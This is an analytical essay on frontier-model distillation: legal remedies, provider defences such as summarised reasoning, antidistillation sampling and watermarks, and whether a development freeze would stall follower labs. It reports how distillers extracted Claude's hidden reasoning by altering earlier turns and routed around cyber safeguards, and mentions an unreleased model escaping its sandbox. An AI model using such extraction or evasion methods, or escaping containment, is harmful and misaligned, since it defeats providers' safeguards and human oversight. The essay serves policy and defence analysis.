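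Just Security gives three replies to the charge of unfairness. The Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to get round restrictions, American companies have to answer for their conduct in American courts, and the government has a security interest that doesn't depend on whether the companies behaved well. Downloading pirated books also gets round the seller, which weakens the first reply. The second is stronger, because the books' authors got paid, while Anthropic has little prospect of collecting anything from a laboratory in China. The third may justify sanctions, but it doesn't answer the charge. The charge also matters in practice, because a provider that calls its own training on copyrighted books fair use can hardly argue that training on its uncopyrighted answers is theft.

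Another complaint is that the bans mainly hurt academics and small developers, because they usually obey the terms and determined followers don't. Sequoia Capital argues that this pushes American developers towards Chinese teacher models. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, began fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a use that Kimi's licence allowed. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned versions of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Sequoia proposes that leading laboratories sell training rights to verified Western companies, and meter and audit how they are used. The rights might cover only older models and exclude dangerous biological and cyber skills.

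As a venture capital firm, Sequoia has an interest in cheaper inputs for start-ups, but its point about Kimi is hard to dismiss. However, its proposal would let licensed companies release their student models openly, so any follower, including the ones the bans are meant to stop, could download them. Limiting licences to research or to models that stay private would avoid this flaw, but would help open developers less.

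Others doubt that anyone can police access to a model as well as governments police chips, and they are right that text is harder to control. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and customs officers can count and seize them. Anyone with an email address and a payment card can open an account with a model provider. The provider does see every request and can close an account immediately, while nobody can switch off most smuggled chips. Smugglers also get around chip controls. In February 2026, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. But a laboratory needs many chips in one place for months, whereas it can collect text from thousands of accounts and keep it for good.

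### Foreign companies, start-ups and individuals

| Tool | Determined foreign company | Domestic start-up | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Account bans, rarely damages | Strong once the provider finds out | Account ban |
| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Trade-secret, misuse and fraud law | Charges that are hard to enforce | Serious if it used false accounts or stolen keys | Same, but seldom worth pursuing |
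| Identity checks and regional bans | Higher costs and delays | Little effect, since it can pass them | Little effect |
| Shared account data | Exposes resellers sooner | May reveal a pattern across providers | Little effect |
| Sanctions and listings | Loss of chips, cloud and partners | Not applicable | Useful against resellers |

Higher prices alone are unlikely to stop a determined foreign company. If enforcement made tokens ten times as expensive, 100 billion tokens from Opus 5.5 would cost $20 million, about a seventh of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. That would be painful but affordable. Enforcement would do more damage by interrupting access. A company that loses its accounts every few days has trouble collecting long agent sessions and may get a new model's outputs months late. The threat of sanctions matters most to companies that want foreign customers and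 investors, and much less to those that sell mainly in China or work for the Chinese military.

A domestic start-up has more to fear from a contract. LinkedIn spent five years in court against hiQ, a small American company that scraped LinkedIn users' profiles. In 2022 a judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Distillation by a start-up is hard to detect, because the company can buy access under its own name and collect training data alongside normal use. But it can still come to light when employees change jobs, or when investors and corporate buyers ask where training data came from.

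An individual is rarely worth suing. A provider that caught a hobbyist training a model like Alpaca on its outputs would probably just close the account. The larger problem is that individuals can publish the outputs they collect. Developers who had never agreed to OpenAI's terms could train on the ChatGPT conversations that users posted on ShareGPT.

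## Can a provider make its outputs hard to learn from?

A provider can make distillation slower and less productive, but no published defence stops a determined follower while leaving the model just as useful to everyone else. The clearest reported success came from blocking requests in one dangerous field. Defences that alter the model's text look strong in simple tests but much weaker once the distiller adapts.

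### Spotting extraction

The simplest defence is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests an account can send. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account sent about 850 requests a day. With a cap of 100, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to collect as much. But an honest developer whose agent makes 40 requests per session would hit that cap midway through the third session of the day, so providers can't set limits very low.

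Providers also use classifiers to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic looks for attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning, as well as the repetitive, coordinated prompts described earlier. When it is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It strengthened these classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

It is hard to tell from a single request whether the sender is distilling the model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who asks for the steps of a proof could be a mathematician or a distiller. Suppose that one request in a thousand belongs to a distillation campaign, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also wrongly flags one honest request in a thousand. About half of the requests it flags will be honest.

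Looking at many requests together is more reliable, but resellers spread each campaign over thousands of accounts. Javaheri and colleagues think providers mostly recognise campaigns after the fact. Looking at requests together also requires providers to keep records. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the report, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Its stated reason is to detect cyberattacks and weapons work spread over many requests, but customers who want Anthropic to keep nothing would be worse off.

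Blocking nearly all requests may not be enough. In the large trial that Anthropic mostly blocked, the laboratory tried a different technique in each of over 12,000 requests, then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

### Hiding what a student could learn from

Many providers once returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have since restricted this because the probabilities make a model easier to copy. A distiller then has to learn from sampled text, which takes more data. Honest customers also lose a convenient way to see how confident the model was in each word.

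Anthropic has also given customers less control over its newest models. Customers can no longer write the beginning of Claude's answer or force it to use a tool, and Anthropic restricts the settings for how it samples tokens. Libon and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, argue that such choices matter for security as well as convenience, because a defence that works with one interface can fail with another.

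The most widely used defence is to return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do. Anthropic also summarises some of the text that Fable 5 writes between tool calls, such as an explanation of what it will check next. A small Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrases and shortens any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens.

Anthropic tested both kinds of summary by fine-tuning base models on transcripts of real use. It counts distillation as successful if training on roughly 10,000 collected transcripts produces a real improvement in coding, cyberattacks or biology. According to ai.rud.is, the summaries clearly reduced the improvement in coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get round them.

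That test measured the students immediately after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this is too early, because a serious follower would go on to reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, one using a teacher's full traces and the other using text derived from summaries and answers. The student trained on the derived text did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the two scored about the same on the harder tests, and both did better than a student trained without distillation. The result was similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

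A likely explanation is that imitation only has to give a student occasional successes for reinforcement learning to build on. An earlier comparison also found that, on easy problems, students learned almost as much from summaries as from full traces. But all these students were small models, and Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, so summaries might give more protection on long agent tasks.

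Hidden reasoning can also leak. Claude's API returns it in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers got Claude to reveal this reasoning by altering earlier parts of the conversation. The API now returns an error if those parts have been changed.

The check applies to every account that uses Fable 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation from new accounts. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning or a linked account can reuse it. Anthropic also prevents earlier Claude models from reading Fable 5.1's reasoning.

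These checks can break honest developers' software, for example when it shortens long conversations or changes an agent's tools partway through. Developers can have the API discard the affected reasoning instead of returning an error, but Claude may then write many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

### Antidistillation sampling

Another approach is to show the reasoning but make it hard to learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher samples each token, so that its text remains plausible but makes a student trained on it perform worse. The provider doesn't know which student a follower will use, so it tests the effect on its own small proxy model.

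Let q(k) be the teacher's probability for token k, and let Δ(k) estimate how much worse the proxy would become at a chosen task if it trained on that token. The teacher draws its next token with these new probabilities:

$$q_{\text{new}}(k) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log q(k)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(k)\right)$$

τ is the sampling temperature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength parameter λ controls how far the teacher's sampling departs from normal in order to harm the student, and λ = 0 gives normal sampling.

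Training the proxy on every possible token to find Δ would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues instead calculate, once, which small change to the proxy's weights would raise its error on the task fastest. They make a damaged copy by moving the weights a distance ε in that direction, then compare the probabilities p that the copy and the original give each token:

$$\Delta(k) \approx \frac{\log p_{\text{damaged}}(k) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(k)}{\varepsilon}$$

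If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token makes the proxy more like the damaged copy. The provider can get both probabilities by running the two small models alongside the teacher.

In the earlier toy case, the teacher continues "The sky is" with blue, grey or green. Suppose that Δ is −1 for blue, 0 for grey and +1 for green, and that τ is 1:

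| Strength λ | Blue | Grey | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

At 0.5, "blue" is still the most likely answer. At 1, the teacher outputs "green" more often than "blue", so the defence makes the answer worse for honest users too.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student, and a proxy from a different model family than the student. They compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which also makes text worse to learn from. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below the score it gets without distillation reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling also pushed the student below that score, but with the teacher still at 70%.

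On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Libon and colleagues report that lowering the student's accuracy by roughly 40% also lowered the teacher's by 20%. That is a large loss for a commercial model, and Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% fall would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

The method also takes time. Allouah and colleagues found that the teacher took 2.9 times as long to generate its answers on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on the harder MATH benchmark. They propose a cheaper defence that blends the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's:

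$$q_{\text{new}}(k) \propto q(k)^{1-\gamma}\, p_{\text{proxy}}(k)^{\gamma}$$

This lowers the probability of tokens that the teacher favours much more strongly than the proxy does, since these may carry knowledge that a student lacks. The setting γ controls the strength. Generation took 1.6 times as long as normal on GSM8K and 2.3 times as long on MATH. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the reasoning as easier to check than reasoning produced with antidistillation sampling, and its ratings broadly agreed with a human rater's on a sample of 30 traces.

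### Rewriting traces and training poor teachers

A provider can also let the teacher reason normally and change the text afterwards. Ma and colleagues had another model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite each trace to make it less useful for training while keeping the answer correct. To find good instructions for the rewriting model, they tried many versions, trained small students on the rewritten traces and used the scores to suggest better instructions.

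The best instructions left students with less than 20% accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH, as much as 61% lower than after training on the original traces. Accuracy fell more for stronger students. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

The rise in the teacher's accuracy probably wouldn't carry over to a frontier model. The rewriting model was much larger than the teacher (120 billion parameters versus 7 billion), but a company with the world's best model has no stronger one to correct it. The company would also have to pay to run a second model on every trace. Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting can make the reasoning considerably worse, which affects customers who read it as well as student models trained on it.

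A third technique, defensive output generation (DOGe), retrains the teacher's last layer so that the teacher's words differ as much as possible from what a proxy student would write. Ma and colleagues report that the text is sometimes unnatural and that the provider can't adjust the strength of the defense without retraining. In their tests, trace rewriting harmed students more than either DOGe or antidistillation sampling did, and it left the teacher more accurate.

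Newer methods are designed to make the changes less obvious, because distillers can discard text they recognise as spoiled. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to keep the reasoning fluent, and argues that researchers should judge a defence by the readability of the traces as well as the teacher's accuracy.

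Some companies already mix false material into their outputs or instructions. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic's API quietly added invented tool descriptions to some sessions. A student model trained on recordings of those sessions could learn to call tools that don't exist.

### What happens when the distiller adapts

Most of these tests assume that the distiller asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that a result means little unless it specifies what the distiller can do. They describe this in three parts:

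- The query budget is how many requests the distiller can send.
- The data budget is how many different prompts it has.
- The interface is what the API lets it control and see, such as sampling settings, token probabilities and summaries.

The first two differ because a distiller can ask the same question more than once. Finding good prompts may also be harder than making more requests.

Libon and colleagues repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same 5,231 prompts and models. Ordinary processing of the collected text alone recovered much of the performance the student had lost to the defence. Combined with more queries, this processing cut the loss at the defence's weaker settings from about 40% to a few percent. With one small addition to the interface as well, the student recovered almost fully at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

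It is fair to assume a larger query budget for the distiller, because the defence makes the teacher wrong more often and honest users have to ask again. If every question were equally hard, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% would raise the average number of tries for a correct answer from 1.1 to 1.4. A distiller can make at least as many tries as an honest user, so a stronger defence justifies assuming that the distiller makes more tries.

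Allouah and colleagues tested a weaker kind of adaptation in *The Distillation Game*. Their adaptive student sends no extra requests and simply gives more weight to the answers that help it most. These are the GSM8K results, with the blended defence in the last row:

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
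| Teacher blended with proxy | 82% | 39% | 49% |

Antidistillation sampling looks like the better defence against an ordinary student, whose score it lowers by 23 points. It lowers an adaptive student's score by only 5 points, about as much as it lowers the teacher's. The pattern is the same on MATH, where adapting raises the student's score from 9% to 13% under both defences, compared with 15% without a defence. Allouah and colleagues consider this recovery a lower limit, since a real distiller could combine several kinds of adaptation.

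Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues trained 0.5-billion-parameter students on text from teachers protected by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on text from the two weaker settings did almost as well as a student trained on normal text, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but it also made the teacher almost useless.

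Trace rewriting has held up better so far. Ma and colleagues tried two ways of adapting to it, and both made the student perform even worse. But they tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the damage would remain after reinforcement learning.

Making outputs hard to learn from is difficult because a clear explanation helps honest users and student models for the same reason. A provider can leave out steps, but if it leaves out too many, customers can switch to a model that explains more.

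### Watermarks that survive in a student

A watermark can help a provider prove distillation after the fact, but it doesn't prevent it. Ma and colleagues insert a secret association between two phrases into 10% of the teacher's traces, instead of making the teacher favour certain words. If a suspected student produces the second phrase when prompted with the first, it probably trained on those traces.

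They compared this method with others on GSM8K, asking each student 20 questions per test. Without a watermark, the teacher scored 89%. A false alarm means the test detected a watermark in a model that had not trained on the teacher's text:

| Watermark | Teacher's accuracy | Detected in Llama 8B | Detected in Llama 3B | Detected in Qwen 1.5B | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret association | 91% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0–2% |
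| Message inserted directly | 89% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0–2% |
| Favoured words | 71% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0–1% |
| Replaced synonyms | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |

The last method detected every student but also flagged nearly every model that hadn't been trained on the teacher's outputs. The secret association was reliable and didn't make the teacher less accurate. It remained detectable after three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student worse at mathematics.

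The evidence is weaker for the way large followers work. Ma and colleagues assumed that the student learned from one teacher and that the distiller didn't know the secret. A follower that mixes text from several teachers might dilute the watermark. A positive result also wouldn't show how the follower got the text. The follower could have bought transcripts or collected answers that users had posted online.

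A fingerprint, in the narrower sense, identifies a model rather than its text. A developer can use one to recognise its own open-weight model after someone has fine-tuned it. This doesn't help against black-box distillation unless a model trained on the original's outputs also picks up the fingerprint.

### The least guarded strong teacher

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes how one follower, Zhipu, responded to a defence that worked. Zhipu wanted to improve the computer security skills of GLM 5.3, a model it was preparing. Its researchers used public collections of vulnerabilities to write hacking challenges, and needed a strong model to solve them.

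They first tried Claude Fable, but its safeguards against cyberattacks degraded the results and they eventually gave up. They switched to another American laboratory's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models because they judged their safeguards weaker.

Javaheri and colleagues consider this kind of blocking a sensible trade-off in a dangerous field. Security researchers lose some help with legitimate work, but most customers don't notice. The same approach can't protect coding or mathematics, because customers pay for those skills.

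If Anthropic's account is right, Fable's safeguards protected Fable but did not stop Zhipu from distilling cyber skills. Protection therefore depends on the least guarded teacher that is still strong enough to be useful. A follower loses little by learning from that model if it is almost as good as the best one, especially since the strongest teacher doesn't always produce the strongest student. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3 is as capable in cyberattacks as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, though this is an impression, not a test result.

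A less guarded model from the same company can also serve as the teacher. In the period Anthropic's August risk report covers, the company summarized text between tool calls only for Fable 5, while the largest distillation campaigns it detected targeted Opus. Whatever closed providers do, followers can get at least what open-weight models offer.

### What hidden reasoning costs users and researchers

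Developers need to know what an agent did and why, especially when it makes a mistake. *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer's complaint, reports that text the model writes during a task can reach the customer as a summary, and that only the final message is certain to arrive word for word. It quotes Amazon's guide for customers who use Fable through its cloud, and says these customers could not turn the summaries off. A developer who sees only a summary can't tell whether an odd statement came from Fable or from the model that wrote the summary.

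Summaries are quicker for users to read, and Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that they can prevent a model from revealing passwords it memorised during training. But outside researchers need the original text to study how a model reached its answer or to check whether the summary is accurate. To compare summaries with full traces from Claude and GPT, Javaheri and colleagues had to extract the hidden reasoning themselves, then disclose their results to the companies. Researchers can get full traces directly from open-weight models, but results from those models may not apply to the strongest closed ones.

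Secret changes to a model's answers create a further problem. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said in its documentation that the safeguards against distillation would be visible, but that separate safeguards against using Fable to develop competing frontier models would not. The hidden safeguards could make Fable's help less effective by altering the customer's prompt or the model's internal workings, and the customer would not be told. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

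WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic soon apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and said it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Without that visible switch, a researcher testing Fable could have mistaken the effect of a safeguard for a weakness in the model. Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting would raise the same objection for far more users, because they deliberately make ordinary-looking reasoning less useful.

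## If the strongest models stopped improving, would followers stall?

Followers would probably slow down but keep improving, unless the halt applied to them too. They would no longer get better models to learn from, but they could still learn from today's models, or at least the open-weight ones, and their own training and research would continue. How soon they caught up would depend on how fast they can advance without help, which nobody has measured.

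It would also depend on what exactly stops. Suppose for now that the halt binds only the American companies with the strongest models.

### Three kinds of freeze

In a training freeze, these companies train no stronger model. In a release freeze, they may train one but must keep it in-house. In an access cut-off, they close their existing models to followers. Each leaves followers with different teachers:

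| | Today's closed models | Stronger closed models | Open-weight models | Saved or bought transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training freeze | Available | Don't exist | Available | Available |
| Release freeze | Available | Exist only inside the companies | Available | Available |
| Access cut-off | Closed, apart from leaks | Closed, if anyone trains them | Available | Available |

A training freeze would be the mildest kind of freeze for distillers, because the best existing model would stay on sale and would not be superseded. A company like MiniMax could collect data from one teacher for a year and find out which data work best, instead of switching to each new Claude model.

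In a release freeze, followers have the same teachers, but a better model exists that they can't reach. Anthropic's restricted Mythos models are a small-scale example. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and that every campaign it found targeted generally available models. Anthropic may have missed some attempts, but resellers can't easily open false accounts when a company chooses its customers individually.

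Withholding a model doesn't keep followers from reaching its level by other means. If Zhipu's GLM 5.3 really matches Mythos 5 at cyberattacks, as one blogger thinks, Zhipu apparently got there without distilling Mythos. A follower could also steal the model itself, which would make distillation unnecessary. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte.

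In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere whose majority owners are based in restricted regions, according to Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony on its behalf. Even so, Anthropic has attributed about 190 million exchanges between March and July 2026 to five Chinese companies. A stricter ban might stop most of that traffic, but it couldn't withdraw open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights 11 days later. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it the best open-weight model at the time. Anyone who downloaded it can train on its output indefinitely.

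### The argument for a cap

The argument that a freeze would also hold back followers goes like this:

1. Followers improve mainly by imitating stronger models.
2. A model that imitates ends up at best about as capable as its teacher.
3. In a freeze, the teachers stop improving.
4. So followers stop near the level of the frozen models.

The conclusion that followers would stall holds only if "mainly" means almost entirely. A follower that owes 70% of its progress to imitation makes the other 30% by other means, so it would eventually pass the frozen models.

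Nobody knows how much of followers' progress comes from distillation. The evidence weakly suggests that it reduces the compute they need several-fold, which would make it a large part of their progress but far from all of it. If the leaders stopped research as well as training, followers would lose new models to distill from and would eventually run out of new methods to copy. They would then have to invent better methods themselves, which Epoch AI considers the only way a follower could get past the frontier.

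A training freeze would also leave in place much of the other American help that tilmanr and Schaeffer list, such as smuggled chips and reinforcement-learning tasks bought from vendors.

Imitators are limited to their teacher's level only if they learn from that one teacher's text alone, and the large Chinese laboratories also do their own reinforcement learning. A frozen teacher can help with that too. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop reinforcement-learning environments and research model architectures, that Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Xiaomi had it reconstruct developers' working environments from recorded sessions. A model that practises in such an environment learns from its own attempts, so it can become better than the model that helped build it. Cutting off access to the teacher would remove this help as well as the teacher's answers.

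Also, only some of the teachers would stop improving. The American closed models would, but followers not bound by any agreement would keep publishing better open-weight models and learning from each other's.

The argument is therefore strongest for a small company that only fine-tunes a downloaded model on Claude's answers, because such a company can't get far beyond the best teacher model it can find. It is much weaker for Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which have their own base models and research teams.

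### A target that stands still

Followers now fall further behind while they copy. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that knows how a new model works on the day of its release. The company still has to train its own version, which might take three months, and by then the leaders have improved further. If the leaders stopped improving, the company would have time to repeat a failed training run or two. It would already know that a model of this ability is possible, and it could pay experts for worked solutions wherever it had no model to copy from.

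Better algorithms would also bring the fixed target closer. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Take a follower with a tenth of the compute that went into the best frozen model. If its own compute never grows, and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, the time it needs is:

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln a}$$

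This gives about 25 months at a factor of 3 and 7 months at a factor of 60. If distillation has already cut the follower's compute needs to a third, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold, and the times fall to 13 and 3.5 months.

These times are probably too short, because the leaders made much of the past progress in algorithms. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which helps the leaders attract talent. A freeze would slow the whole field if it stopped the leaders' research. If it stopped only large training runs, thousands of their researchers would still be looking for ways to get more from less compute, and their ideas would reach followers through papers and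 job changes.

Followers have also made important inventions, such as the reinforcement-learning method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute pushes these companies to try risky ideas that save a lot of it.

A shortage of chips may limit followers more than the loss of teachers would. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* reports that Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper cites an analysis putting Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. But a chip shortage matters less if the frontier is frozen, because followers then need only a fixed amount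 of effective compute and can take longer to reach it.

### How long would it take to catch up?

Take the average gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between the best open-weight models and the frontier in early 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose that all help from the frontier stops and the follower continues at a share s of that pace. The time to close a gap of g points, with the frontier's old pace written as r, is:

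$$t = \frac{g}{s \times r}$$

| Follower's own pace | Time to reach the frozen level | Position after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (full pace) | 7 months | 20 points above |
| 7 points a year (half) | 14 months | 6 points above |
| 3.5 points a year (a quarter) | 27 months | 1 point below |
| 0 (all progress was borrowed) | Never | 8 points below |

The last row assumes that followers can no longer use the frontier models at all. They could still use them during a training freeze, so even a pure imitator would rise most of the way to the frozen level before it stopped improving. The times in the other rows would also be shorter.

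Epoch AI estimated the lag in the same period at four months rather than seven, mostly because it counts two models as level unless one is significantly better, and the scores are quite uncertain. It gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. On its stricter test, the lag is six months. A follower that is statistically level can still be several points behind, so the gap in points is the better basis for this calculation.

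Uneven progress can explain the remaining month. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November 2025, already higher than Kimi K2.6's later score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on 23 April 2026, three days after K2.6 came out. K2.6 was then 6.6 points behind, or 5.7 months at 14 points a year, although Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score only about five months earlier. New models raise the frontier in jumps, so the lag on any given day can be somewhat longer or shorter than the trend implies.

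The frontier has moved faster since then, but the newest figures change the result only slightly. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 points, nearly 15 above GPT-5.5 Pro's score 200 days earlier, a pace of about 27 points a year. Epoch AI re-estimates its scale as results come in, so scores published months apart may not be fully comparable. Raschka's lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a different index, but at 27 points a year it would be about 7 ECI points. A follower gaining 14 points a year would close that gap in 6 months, one gaining 7 would take 12, and one gaining 3.5 would take 23.

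The lag could also be longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A follower that started a year behind and kept half of the frontier's old pace would need two years to catch up.

One estimate suggests that half is about right. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. A Chinese laboratory on its own would then advance at 53% of the American pace and close 8 points in 13 months. The 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same rule held for the tenfold compute gap that Epoch AI describes,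 the follower's research would be a little under a third as fast, and closing the 8 points would take 22 months.

These calculations all assume that a follower improves at a constant pace. It would probably improve faster at first, while repeating what others had done, and more slowly once it had to make new advances itself. The two-year positions in the table are therefore less certain than the catch-up times.

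### When a follower draws level

Once a follower reached the frozen level, its next model could become the best in the world. If it released the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, every other developer would have full access to a better teacher model than any the American companies offered. Companies that only imitate would start improving again, limited by the strongest follower's pace instead of by the freeze.

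The follower might also keep its weights closed. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Other followers would then be in the same position as today, except that the company protecting its model would be Chinese.

Equally good models wouldn't make China as powerful as the United States. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, so the United States could run about nine times as many copies, in business or in the military. That offers some reassurance to an American government worried about losing its lead, but little to people who want a freeze because they consider more capable models dangerous, since a single follower could train one.

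Followers might not want to go further. An essay in Lawfare argues that China isn't in an all-out race to artificial general intelligence. When Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying them to create demand for Chinese chips, even though the H200 is better. The essay also notes that China's registration process, which more than 700 generative models had been through by the end of 2025, hadn't stopped the industry from moving quickly. The chip decision is good evidence that Beijing will accept some delay for other goals. But a government that expects a long competition might also give up better chips now to become independent later, and the chance to overtake frozen rivals could change its calculations.

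### The pauses of autumn 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their own work:

- OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk.
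- OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, as described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Parrack reports that it also cancelled a release.
- Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says it has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

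No company withdrew its existing models. Claude Fable 5.2 was still on Anthropic's price list on 1 December. A follower that had access to the strongest public models before a pause could keep using them during it.

The delays were also too short to show whether followers would stall. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Other companies kept working while one paused, and even the paused company continued its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

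The case of GPT-6 Astra suggests that delaying a release may do little to slow followers. In mid-August, OpenAI had not yet released Astra and thought it might be too dangerous to handle in the usual way. By late October, press reports claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot were training on it. If the reports are right, followers went from having no access to Astra to learning from it in about ten weeks.

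Anthropic's pause on general releases comes closer to a real test, because it has no fixed end. If it lasts and other companies also pause, researchers could check whether Chinese models level off near Fable 5.2. The result would still be hard to interpret, because tighter chip controls and stronger defences against distillation could also slow followers down.

### What the debate assumes about followers

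Most people in the American debate about slowing AI expect China to keep going. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said in September that the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they build, but also stressed the need to stay ahead.

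This is compatible with the government's claim that distillation is the core of Chinese companies' strategy, even though an American freeze should hold back companies that depend so heavily on American models. Followers would still catch up to near the frozen level before stalling, so the United States would lose its lead even if the cap worked perfectly. Someone who cares mainly about staying ahead can therefore oppose a freeze whether or not followers would stall. Whether they would stall matters much more to someone who cares mainly about the danger of stronger models.

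Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain this time by acting together, without giving up the American lead. In November, he called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He would combine the slowdown with export controls and try to coordinate with China. A lead of 6 to 12 months wouldn't cover a delay of one or two years if followers kept up their pace, so his plan depends on chip controls, less distillation or Chinese cooperation to make up the difference.

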